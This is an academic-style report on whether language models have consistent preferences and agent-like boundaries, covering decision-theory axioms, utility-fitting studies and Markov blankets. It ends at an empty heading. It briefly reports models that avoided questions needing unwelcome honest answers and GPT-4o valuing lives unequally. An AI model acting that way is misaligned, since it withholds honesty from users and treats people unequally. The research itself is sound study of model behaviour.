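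Decision-makers usually don't know the odds. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage addressed this by considering acts whose results depend on unknown facts. From a longer list of axioms, he derived both a utility function and subjective probabilities. Suppose a system can bet that the left button will work next time or that a fair coin will land heads, and the prize is the same. If it prefers to bet on the button, its subjective probability that the button will work is above one half.

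*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* describes something close to this test. The paper infers a single hidden belief from some of a model's responses and uses that belief to predict the others, for instance predicting decisions from answers to questions about probability. The predictions were good for highly capable models, with R² values of 60–90%. The strongest models nearly followed the rule that an expected-utility maximiser would use, which is to act whenever the belief passes a fixed threshold. Passing this test requires much less than satisfying Savage's axioms, but a system with no stable beliefs would fail it.

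### A cycle that costs money

Suppose a system holds a ticket for one of three doors and can pay $1 to swap it for another. It prefers the red door to the green one, green to blue, and blue to red, each strongly enough to pay for the swap. Starting with red, it pays $1 for blue, $1 for green and $1 to get red back. It now has its original ticket and $3 less, and nothing in its preferences stops it from repeating the swaps.

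Suppose an agent prefers red to green, green to blue, and blue to red. Someone could charge it a small fee for each trade to a color it prefers, until it holds its original color and has less money. This is called a money pump. No utility function fits these preferences, because red would need a higher number than green, green a higher number than blue, and blue a higher number than red.

Decision theorists often use money pumps to argue that a sensible agent would satisfy the axioms. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one because of its preferences, but that together lose it money. The argument has gaps because a system that violates the axioms can sometimes avoid the loss. If it looks ahead, it may refuse the first trade, and if it keeps a record, it can refuse to pay for something it has already given up.

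Completeness is especially hard to defend by arguing that violating it leads to losses. Suppose a system has no preference between a red ticket and a blue one, and still has none when a small refund is added to the red ticket. If it were indifferent between the original tickets, the refund would make it prefer red, so its preferences must be incomplete. Someone could persuade it to swap the red ticket with the refund for the blue one, and then the blue one for the red ticket without the refund, which leaves it worse off. But it can avoid this loss without completing its preferences, by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

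### Why the theorem can't pick out agents by itself

The theorem doesn't specify how finely to describe an outcome. For the system that went round the three doors, the outcomes could be "blue, having just swapped red for it", "red, having kept it", and so on. No outcome then appears twice in the series, so there is no cycle. A utility of 2 for any swap and 0 for keeping a ticket explains everything the system did: it values swapping itself, and it paid 3 for three swaps.

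When outcomes are described this finely, a utility function can fit almost any behaviour. For example, a script that always presses left maximises the number of left presses. This is the triviality objection to representation theorems. The trivial goals that cause problems for predictive measures of goal-directedness arise in the same way. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) mentions the objection briefly and argues that the real test is whether the fitted preferences generalise to new cases.

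Language models provide a particularly direct example. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model has to state its choice in a single token, its selection rule has exactly the form of a standard economic model of choice, the conditional logit. If the only possible answers are "A" and "B", and the model's raw scores for them are a and b, then

P(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

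An economist would call a and b utilities. If they differ by 2, the model picks the option with the higher utility 88% of the time. This holds for every such model and every prompt, whether or not the model has anything worth calling a preference. It would be informative if an option kept roughly the same utility when its label, its position and the alternatives changed. The same study distinguishes coherence about the economic content of a choice from invariance to irrelevant features, and finds that models can differ sharply on the two.

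Restricting the outcomes to whether the door opens also helps somewhat. With the usual wiring, the script chooses a 0.9 chance of an open door over a 0.1 chance, but when the wiring is swapped, it chooses the 0.1 chance. No utility function that values an open door over a shut one fits both choices. A utility function that values them equally does, since an indifferent system may press either button. Complete indifference satisfies all four axioms, so any system, even a rock, counts as consistent if it is treated as indifferent.

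### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt to fit utility functions to language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and presented the outcomes in both orders.

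Since the answers varied, they fitted a model in which each outcome's utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

This fit is informative because Mazeika and colleagues described the outcomes in advance and tested the utilities on choices they had not used for fitting. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and one mean and one variance per outcome can't reproduce every possible set of answers. The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one with the doors, compared with the 25% expected if a system decided every pair by tossing a coin.

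Mazeika and colleagues also tested the expected utility property by comparing a model's utility for a lottery, such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0", with the average of its utilities for the two prizes. They derived the utilities from how reliably the model chose one outcome over another, which does not guarantee that these two numbers agree. The numbers were closer in more capable models, including for events with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028.

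In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". These systems include some values that no developer would choose. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

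### Order, wording and intensity

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities depended on how they asked. They translated and reworded the questions, added typing errors, changed the option labels and put long software logs before the questions. The rankings for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes.

The order of the options mattered more. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. With $10,000 it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as expressing indifference when the format forces a choice, and they show that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit better.

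That is plausible, but if GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it must prefer $3,100 to the car. If it still picked the same position in both orders at $3,100, and again at $4,000, that would suggest that it doesn't rank the money and the car at all, even as equals, which violates completeness. Averaging over the two orders records a 50–50 choice in both cases, so it can't distinguish indifference from a missing preference.

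Other researchers found more instability. *Style over Story* (2025) cites several studies in which small changes in phrasing, position or order altered models' answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) varies the order of the options, the wording of the question and whether the model is told to play a role, such as a professional comedian choosing the funnier joke. It argues that several rankings predict a model's choices better than a single ranking does.

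*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether a single stable utility function could reproduce models' judgements of items offered at a price. The models judge on behalf of a person whose tastes the prompt describes. Inconsistency in these judgements therefore shows that a model is an unreliable stand-in for that person, but it is weaker evidence about any preferences the model itself has.

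Ajayi and colleagues took statements from *Utility Engineering* and made each one into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 ladders and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A consistent model should choose a more desirable version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a less desirable version over that alternative.

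On average, only 59.5% of the resulting curves never fell. The best result was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time. A model might therefore prefer version 5 to version 4, but choose version 4 over some third statement more often than it chooses version 5 over that statement.

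This test is severe because one small dip in a curve counts as a failure. Suppose a chooser has perfectly orderly preferences but some randomness in its choices, so that it has a 50% chance of picking version 4 and a 55% chance of picking version 5. In two independent sets of 20 trials, one for each version, it would still pick version 5 less often about one time in three. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this noise by always taking the model's most likely answer, so noise can't explain all the failures. But their more lenient measures gave much better results. For about 95% of the ladders, knowing a statement's position improved predictions of new choices. The models respond to how good an outcome is, but they don't rank similar outcomes reliably.

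Ajayi and colleagues dispute that coherence grows with scale, because GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4. They find that reasoning helps more, raising the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, though it lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran a different kind of test on 20 models and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The effect of scale may well depend on the kind of consistency measured.

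### A measurement on a base model

Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models for most of their experiments. Ajayi and colleagues included one base model, GLM-4.5 Base, which came last. Only 10.1% of its curves never fell, compared with 79.5% for the further-trained GLM-4.5 with reasoning off. Further training seems to have created most of the consistency.

The comparison is not quite fair, however. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from the probabilities it gave to the answers, which almost never tie, whereas a chat assistant that gives the same answer at every step of a ladder produces a flat curve, which passes. Seven untied numbers in random order would rise at every step only about 0.02% of the time (1 in 5,040), so the base model's 10.1% is far above chance. Position on the ladder also helped to predict the base model's new choices for 99% of the ladders.

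The base model's choices therefore roughly follow how desirable an outcome is. It is much less clear whether they reflect the model's own preferences, because it may only be predicting how people answer such questions, and people usually prefer the better outcome.

### Do the preferences predict actions?

In the studies above, the models mostly chose between descriptions, but Wang and colleagues also made them carry out the task they chose. The models tended to choose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They also preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write when left to write freely. In a 2025 welfare assessment quoted by Daily Nous (2025), Anthropic reported "consistent behavioral preferences" in Claude, which avoided work that could contribute to harm and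 preferred creative, helpful and philosophical conversations.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect their effort as well as their choices. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told each model that it was competing, for example to write the best essay, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Other language models judged the results without knowing which version each came from.

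Work done for the preferred outcome did not detectably beat work done for the other outcome. Across 8,400 pairs, it won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). It did not win reliably more often than chance in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

The models were not already doing their best, because their work improved enough to win 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of the competition and of doing well. Their behaviour therefore cannot be explained as that of an expected utility maximiser that always does its best because it has no reason to save effort. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, but they did produce worse work when the sponsor was going to fund something plainly harmful. That reaction may come from safety training and need not depend on a ranking of outcomes.

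Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices should not count as evidence that a model's preferences affect its behaviour elsewhere. They cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A fitted utility function therefore seems to predict a model's choices and recommendations fairly well, but its task performance poorly.

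### What does a chat assistant want?

For an interpretationist, these results are the relevant evidence, because beliefs and desires can predict a system's actions only if the system is roughly consistent. If a system chose a red door over a green one in the morning and the green door over the red one at noon, with no change in what it knew, a stable desire for either door would explain very little. Interpretationism is also less exposed to the triviality objection than a bare representation theorem, because it requires beliefs and desires to predict behaviour, and a utility function that can be written only after seeing the behaviour predicts nothing.

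*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes a case where ascribing beliefs and intentions to a model would help explain how its words refer to things. A model can invent a new name for a new thing. If the model only passes on meanings from human text, it is hard to see how the name refers to anything, whereas a system with beliefs and intentions could mean something by it.

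In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions that several theories set for representing the world. But they hold that having beliefs and desires also requires robust dispositions to act.

On an interpretationist reading, Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that a chat assistant does not want the outcomes it ranks highly, at least not in the way a person would. If it did, the chance to bring them about should have improved its essays. A desire to give the response the request calls for explains more of its behaviour. It accounts for the effect of urging the model to do well, and for its orderly answers to forced choices, since a request to choose calls for a sensible choice. It doesn't account for the dislike of tedious tasks and unwelcome answers that Wang and colleagues found. An interpretationist could add these as further desires,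 as we do for a conscientious employee who puts off the filing. Someone who thinks real desires require more than this can take the account as a description of behaviour only.

The case is easier to make for some scaffolded systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses simulated characters that combine a language model with a memory and plans. One character began with the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party, and its actions tended to bring the party about, given what it had observed. On views that identify desires with such dispositions, this is a reason to say it wanted the party.

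### Three systems at the doors

None of these studies tests a base model, a chat assistant and a scaffolded system side by side against the full set of axioms, so the verdicts below come from applying the axioms to the evidence above.

Suppose a base model continues stories about three characters equally often. Ann ranks the doors red, green, blue. Ben ranks them green, blue, red, and Cara ranks them blue, red, green. Each character's preferences are consistent. Across all the stories, however, red ranks above green two times in three, green above blue two times in three, and blue above red two times in three. If we treat the base model as a single chooser, its preferences therefore form a cycle. We could remove the cycle by including the character in the description of the outcome ("Ann gets red"), but then the preferences would be Ann's, Ben's and Cara's rather than the model's. So the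 preferences of a base model as a whole aren't consistent enough for decision theory, unless the context keeps it to one character.

**The chat assistant.** A chat assistant's steady persona avoids most of this. Its choices satisfy completeness and transitivity approximately, and in the larger models they come close to the expected utility property. It fails if the axioms have to hold exactly. The consistency also depends on the persona staying the same. When Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump only 0.13. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect inside two models. A probe that predicts how favourably a model rates a task gives low scores to harmful tasks, but the pattern reverses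 when the model plays an evil character. (Whether the preferences belong to the persona or the weights is a separate question.)

A scaffolded system can lose real money by being inconsistent. Suppose it must pay for each button press, and a left press opens the door nine times in ten. If the system pays 5 for a left press, an open door must be worth at least 5/0.9 ≈ 5.6 to it. If it later refuses to pay 4 for the same press, with nothing else changed, an open door must be worth at most 4/0.9 ≈ 4.4, so no single value fits both decisions.

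A record of its actions can protect a scaffolded system from a money pump. A model that reads in its context that it has paid for three swaps and is back at the option it started with has the information it needs to stop. If the scaffold deletes the record, the pump can start again. A system that follows instructions may also go in a circle because its user keeps changing them, in which case the inconsistency is the user's. Within one task and one set of instructions, a scaffolded system built on a capable model probably comes closest to satisfying the axioms over outcomes in the world. That is a guess, because forced choices between sentences are poor evidence of how a system behaves over a long series of actions.

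### Is consistency necessary, or sufficient?

Consistent preferences are not sufficient for agency in any ordinary sense of the word. The rock and the always-left script satisfy the axioms by being indifferent to everything. Rich and stable preferences would not be enough either, because a program could store a table of 500 utilities, answer every forced choice from it, and do nothing else. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that part of what researchers measure in chat assistants may resemble such a table.

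If people count as agents, an agent's preferences don't have to be exactly consistent either. The economist Maurice Allais described a violation in 1953. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of a million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from each, so these preferences violate independence.

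A weaker claim is more plausible, that an agent's preferences must be consistent enough for its actions to work toward the same outcome. A system that preferred the red door at one step and the blue door at the next would keep undoing its own work. To avoid this, it needs a fairly stable ranking of the outcomes that matter for its task while the task lasts, but not a complete ranking of all possible outcomes. Some scaffolded systems already meet this requirement, such as those that kept managing the simulated portfolio for profit.

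## Is there a boundary between the system and its environment?

Every test so far has required someone to decide what belongs to the system. In the two-button task, we counted the presses as the system's choices and the wiring as part of its environment. The division is less clear for a language model whose memory is a text file that other programs can read and edit. Boundary criteria are meant to identify the variables that separate the inside of a system from everything else. Some researchers treat any system with such a boundary as a simple kind of agent.

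### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 for use in statistical inference. Researchers who apply it to living things, such as Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020), in *Markov blankets in the brain*, divide the variables into four groups:

- Internal states (μ) are inside the boundary.
- External states (η) are outside it.
- Sensory states (s) affect the internal states, but the internal states don't affect them directly.
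- Active states (a) affect the external states, but the external states don't affect them directly.

The sensory and active states together form the blanket, b, if they meet the condition

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

Once someone knows the state of the blanket, learning about the inside tells them nothing more about the outside, and vice versa. For a woman standing at the two buttons, the wiring is external, the state of her brain is internal, the light reaching her eyes is sensory, and the movement of her finger is active.

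The formula can fail when the woman remembers earlier presses. Suppose both wirings are equally likely at the start and nobody changes them. The woman presses left twice, and the second press fails. If we know only that last press and its result, the odds are 9 to 1 that the wires are swapped. If we also learned from her memory that the first press failed, the odds would rise to 81 to 1. If we learned that it had worked, they would drop to even. The formula fails here because her memory contains information about the wiring that the current state of the blanket doesn't. It holds if b stands for the whole history of presses and results, which is how *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) states the condition.

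### What active inference adds

A blanket is only a pattern of statistical independence. Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, adds an account of what the system does behind it. Given a blanket, one can interpret the internal states as beliefs about the external ones, a step that *A tale of two densities* describes as fairly straightforward. The theory then describes the system as keeping its surprise low, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that its model gives to what it senses. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate, so the theory works with an upper bound called variational free energy:

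F = −log p(s) + KL[ q(η) ‖ p(η | s) ].

Here q(η) is the system's current belief about the outside, and the KL term, which is never negative, measures how far this belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues explain in *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) that a system can lower F in two ways. It can change its internal states to reduce the KL term, a process they call perception. It can also change its active states, which affects what it senses and therefore the surprise itself.

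Suppose a system assigns a 10% probability to the wires being swapped, presses left and finds the door shut. It had assigned that result a probability of 0.18, so the surprise is −log₂ 0.18 ≈ 2.5 bits. If it keeps its old belief, F is about 3.0 bits. If it raises the probability of a swap to 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to 2.5 bits. Changing the belief further cannot lower F, but the system can still choose its next presses so that it senses what it expects.

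These expectations also encode the system's goals. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak et al., 2024) explains that active inference has no separate reward or utility function, because the system's model of the world already includes its preferences. For example, a system that "wants" a door open has a model that predicts an open door, and it acts to make that prediction come true.

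### Why a blanket is not enough

Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary agent that optimises the evidence for its own existence, but they point out that this would include coupled pendulums. *The Problem of Meaning* adds that some people have argued for including pebbles. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, reports that the probability of finding a blanket between a system's parts approaches 1 as the system gains variables, though these are "soft" blankets that don't completely separate the parts. Having a blanket therefore doesn't distinguish agents from other complex systems.

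The weakness is that the script that always presses left has as good a Markov blanket as a system that learns from its failures, even though the script ignores every result. Hipólito and colleagues point out that a blanket survives the loss of a dependency, for example if the active states stop responding to the sensory states. Only new dependencies can destroy it.

Kirchhoff and colleagues respond by distinguishing "mere" active inference, which pendulums have, from "adaptive" active inference, in which a system can adjust how its surroundings affect it and how it affects them. This brings the account closer to the causal test, but the requirement to adapt now does most of the work, and the blanket contributes little. *A Matter of Time* (2026) is more sceptical still. On its account, a blanket may help to redescribe the difference between inside and outside once it exists, but can't explain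 where it comes from. (Whether an agent has to produce its own boundary is a separate question.)

### Leaks in both directions

Real boundaries also let things through. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) mentions the criticism that Markov blankets fit poorly with open systems with porous or short-lived boundaries. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch has proposed a version that measures how much leaks through the boundary.

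Critch divides the state of the world at each moment into an interior or "viscera" (V), an active boundary (A), a passive boundary (P) and an environment (E). The interior should affect the environment only through A, and the environment should affect the interior only through P. Critch calls this an approximate directed Markov blanket. It is directed because it keeps track of which way influence flows, whereas the formula above stays the same if we swap inside and outside. The leaks are

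infiltration = I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

exfiltration = I( Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ ),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The boundary is perfect if both leaks are zero at every step. The woman's memory causes no trouble here, because infiltration measures only what the environment adds to her next state beyond her present one.

Suppose someone sets the wiring at random before each press, and an operator who can see the wires secretly writes their state into the system's memory. This is an infiltration of 1 bit per press, or about 0.53 bits if the operator gets the state wrong one time in ten. If the operator sends the same information as an ordinary message, it arrives through P and there is no infiltration. Exfiltration works in the other direction. If someone reads the system's private notes and rewires the door to thwart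 its plan, the interior has affected the environment without the system acting.

The size of a leak depends on what usually happens. If nobody ever changes the wiring, the operator's secret notes carry no information about anything that could have varied, so the infiltration is zero. MEG has the same weakness, and the remedy for both is to consider what would happen if someone intervened.

Critch describes living systems rather than defining agents, and says that such systems are often not very agentic. The account requires that their decisions help to preserve the boundary. Critch also rejects the assumption that they minimise surprise.

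### Where is a language model's blanket?

For a language model, the obvious choice is to treat the context as the sensory states, the sampled token as the active state and the activations as the internal states. No source cited here works out this mapping in detail, so this report applies the definition directly to reach the verdicts below.

Because the weights are fixed, the context determines the activations. Someone could erase all the activations after each token and recompute them from the text. (Programs do keep some from one token to the next, but only to save time.) So anyone who has the context and the weights would learn nothing more about the outside world by looking at the activations. The independence formula holds, but trivially, as it would for a pocket calculator.

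This argument holds only if the context is complete. Some programs drop the oldest text but keep activations computed while it was still there, and those activations may preserve traces of it that nobody could recover from the remaining text. The model's arithmetic can also vary slightly depending on which other requests the hardware is processing at the same time, which is usually harmless but is, in Critch's terms, a tiny leak inwards.

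The weights are a larger exception, because they encode much about the world that isn't in the context, such as the capital of France. The argument therefore shows only that the model has acquired no private history since training. To cover training as well, we would have to count the training text among the sensory states.

Whether the activations are private also depends on the observer. A user without the weights can't recompute them, so they may well contain information hidden from that user. That information can carry over to the next turn only if the context still determines it.

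### Keeping a secret

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the game Hangman, in which one player thinks of a word and the other guesses it letter by letter. An assistant can choose a word in its hidden reasoning, but the standard chat interfaces the paper describes discard this reasoning after each turn, so on the next turn the assistant has only the public transcript.

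They prove that such an assistant can't play the game correctly. Suppose two words both fit the transcript so far, and the player guesses a letter that appears in only one of them. The correct reply depends on which word the assistant chose. But its reply probabilities depend only on the transcript, which is the same in both cases, so they can't be right for both words.

The proof assumes that the assistant could have chosen either word. It doesn't apply to a program with a single word built into it, or to a model that always derives the same word from the same opening message, because each could recompute the secret every time instead of remembering it.

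In the experiment, four models each played 50 games per type of memory. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed, reject four others that also fitted the clues, and not have given the word away earlier.

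With only the transcript, the models passed between 2% and 12% of the time. Four existing memory systems, which store and look up parts of the conversation, did no better, at 0% to 14%. When a fixed procedure had the model rewrite a private note on every turn, the pass rates rose to 76%, 98%, 92% and 100%. The notes were typically under 100 tokens. Pass rates were lower, at 12% to 78%, when the models controlled the timing of updates to the note.

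The results were more mixed when the model played a patient with a hidden illness. Private notes raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 12% to 18%. One of the lookup systems reached 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. This may be because the symptoms in the transcript often pointed to the same illness, so the model could work it out again without having stored it.

A private note changes the Markov blanket if we draw the boundary around the model and the note together. Random sampling helped choose the word, and only the note records the choice, so the system has a private history and nobody can recover its internal state from the public conversation. If we draw the boundary around the model alone, the note is part of the context and therefore a sensory state.

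Having a private history doesn't make something an agent. A sealed envelope with a word inside has one too.

### Three boundaries at the two buttons

We can draw the boundary in several places, depending on how much of the technology we count as the system. A forward pass is a single run of the model, which produces the probabilities for one token.

| Boundary around | Sensory states | Active states | Internal states |
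|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The whole context, including the record of presses | One token | Activations |
| The assistant in one conversation | The user's messages | The assistant's replies | Stored transcript, any private notes, activations |
| One scaffolded system | Lines reporting whether the door opened | Button presses | Stored record, any private notes, activations |

**One forward pass** is too brief to count as an agent by most of the criteria discussed so far. Requesting even one press may take several tokens, which is more than a single pass can produce. The pass receives the record of earlier presses as input and ends before the door moves.

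*Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) models a user and a computer as two agents that form each other's environment. Each perceives and acts only through its own Markov blanket. In this model, a door the user can see is two blankets away from a chat assistant, because information about it has to pass through the user first. We could also draw one boundary around both the user and the assistant. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes how the outward-facing blanket states of several agents can form a collective blanket. Here, those states would be the user's eyes and the finger they use to operate the door, and the conversation would be inside the boundary.

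The scaffolded system has the most direct contact with the door. Its record of presses and results is mostly a copy of what crossed the boundary, so it contains little private history. The system doesn't need private history to cope with a swap, because the record is just as useful when someone else has a copy. If the scaffold deletes the results, the system can no longer pass the causal test, but its blanket is as good as before. The boundary criterion therefore doesn't distinguish between the two versions.

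A scaffolded agent's boundary is easy to breach. A programming assistant may keep its notes on the same disk as the files it edits, where the user or another program can change them. It may even use a tool to rewrite the notes itself, so that its actions change its internal states through what was supposed to be its environment. One could avoid this by treating the notes as external, like a person's paper notebook. Da Costa and colleagues observe that the boundary in active inference usually surrounds an agent's brain and leaves its body outside. By analogy, the model would be inside and the tools and files outside. Hipólito and colleagues hold that no scale is privileged for drawing such boundaries, at least in the brain.

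### From action back to perception

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models are atypical active inference agents. It treats a model's outputs as the active states of its Markov blanket and its training text as the sensory states. The outputs affect the world because people publish them on web pages, carry out plans a model suggests, feed its output to other software and pick up ideas from it. Some of these effects then appear in the text developers use to train the next model.

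A language model's actions can affect what it later perceives, but in 2023 this feedback was very weak. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and little of what a model did in use fed back to it. Kulveit and colleagues consider this the main difference between language models and living things, and they see it as a difference of degree.

Since perception here takes place during training, the system that perceives and acts is a series of models. Kulveit and colleagues add that successive models would have to be similar enough to "self-identify" with each other. They also note that a model's output becomes part of its input, with nothing to distinguish it from the rest, and compare this to a person who can't tell their own actions from outside influences. The base model writing about the woman at the door is an extreme case, because all the new text it receives after the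 prompt is text it has just produced.

They expected developers to strengthen the loop in three ways:

1. A model's outputs end up on the internet and become training data for the next model.
2. Developers fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
3. Developers update a model's weights continuously while people use it.

Tool use has since closed the feedback loop within the context, so a scaffolded system can read the result of one action before it chooses the next. The loop now takes seconds instead of a year. Kulveit and colleagues already counted web search and learning from the context as a minimal version of this. Current systems differ in scale, since a single task can involve hundreds of these rounds.

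Training on a model's own outputs has added a second feedback loop, through the weights. In reinforcement learning on code, for example, developers adjust the weights based on whether the model's programs work, so its outputs affect its later behavior. But this can all happen in training environments before release, whereas Kulveit and colleagues were concerned with feedback from a model's use in the world. Methods that alternate between use and training come closer to this, but the feedback is slow.

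Kulveit and colleagues also predicted that a tighter loop would teach models to change the world to match their predictions. Reinforcement learning on code is a poor test of this because it rewards working programs rather than accurate predictions. Ordinary training doesn't clearly create an incentive to do this, even on text that includes earlier models' outputs, because that text is already fixed when the new model predicts it.

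A supporter of active inference could reply that rewards and predictions are interchangeable. Da Costa and colleagues mention that one can interpret log probabilities as rewards, so a model trained to write working code in effect "expects" its code to work. This keeps the theory applicable to language models, but any reward the developers choose can be interpreted the same way, so the interpretation does little to predict what a model with a closed loop will do.

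### Does the blanket belong to the system or to the description?

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that the literature on active inference confuses features of models with features of the world. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a feature of a diagram that a researcher draws to represent dependencies between variables. They call this a Pearl blanket. Friston and others often treat blankets as physical boundaries in the world, which Bruineberg and colleagues call Friston blankets. The mathematics doesn't establish that a Pearl blanket corresponds to a physical boundary, so anyone who uses a blanket to show where an organism ends needs further premises, and the conclusion depends on those premises.

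In a 2013 simulation, Friston aimed to show Markov blankets forming spontaneously in a "primordial soup" of particles that exert both mechanical and electrochemical forces on each other. To find the blanket, he drew a link from one particle to another only if the first affected the second electrochemically. A researcher who also counted the mechanical forces might have found a different blanket, or none.

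Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the theory distinguishes two models: the scientist's model of the system, and the system's own model of its surroundings, in the thin sense that its internal states track what is outside. The theory describes "that part of the territory that behaves as if it were a map", so they see no confusion in saying that such a system makes inferences. They accept that researchers sometimes mistake a model for reality, and *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) also concedes that this remains possible in principle.

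This is a reasonable defence of describing a system as if it made inferences. It is less helpful for finding the system's boundary, because a system can have a model of its surroundings only once someone has separated the two. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) mentions an algorithm that discovers blankets in measurements over space and time, which would leave less of the decision to the researcher. The researcher still has to choose what to measure, and the algorithm assumes a particular kind of statistical model.

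Even complete data about a scaffolded system would not settle where its boundary lies. The system's notes are sensory states if the boundary surrounds only the model, and internal states if it surrounds the whole system. The independence formula holds for both boundaries as long as nobody tampers with the notes.

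## Must an agent set its own goals and keep itself going?

One tradition in biology and philosophy takes living things as its model of an agent, and its standard is in some ways much stricter than the earlier criteria. A bacterium's metabolism, for example, makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, so the position of its boundary isn't up to the observer. The membrane in turn holds together the chemicals that the metabolism needs, and the bacterium falls apart if this process stops.

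This tradition also answers a problem with the explanatory and decision-theoretic criteria, which is that an observer can find a goal to fit almost any behaviour. We can say that the script that always presses left "wants" to do so, but nothing goes wrong for the script if someone prevents it. But a bacterium dies if it can't find food, so food is good for it however anyone describes its behaviour.

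### Three conditions and a bacterium

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde compared definitions of agency from robotics, philosophy and other fields. The common core was that an agent does something by itself according to some goal or norm. They turned this into three conditions, which they held to be necessary and together sufficient. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, restate them and apply them to language models:

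1. Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
2. Normativity: its self-production gives it norms, because some conditions keep it going and others destroy it.
3. Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its behaviour, and adjusts its exchanges with the environment according to those norms.

The bacterium meets all three. Its metabolism continuously makes the parts that carry out the metabolism, along with the membrane. Sugar is good for it because sugar keeps this process going, and chemicals that damage the membrane are bad for it. When it swims towards sugar, it changes its own situation to get what it needs. If a current carried it to the same place, it would benefit just as much, but it wouldn't have acted. Barandiaran and Almendros make this point with a person in hospital, who gets better because of a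 nurse's actions and is in that respect a patient rather than an agent.

A thermostat clearly fails the first two conditions. A factory made it, and its owner repairs it. The owner also chooses its target temperature, and a thermostat in a cold room is in no worse condition than one in a warm room. It fails the third condition less clearly. It switches the heater and so changes what it measures next, but it would have to do this according to its own norms, and it has none.

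The conditions don't strictly require a metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that people are also agents at a second level, where habits sustain one another. A habit lasts only if the person keeps acting on it, and a network of habits can form an identity with its own norms. Their example is a philosopher struggling to write a paper well. Writing a bad paper wouldn't threaten the philosopher's metabolism, but it would be a failure by the standards of someone who identifies as a philosopher.

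### What language models lack

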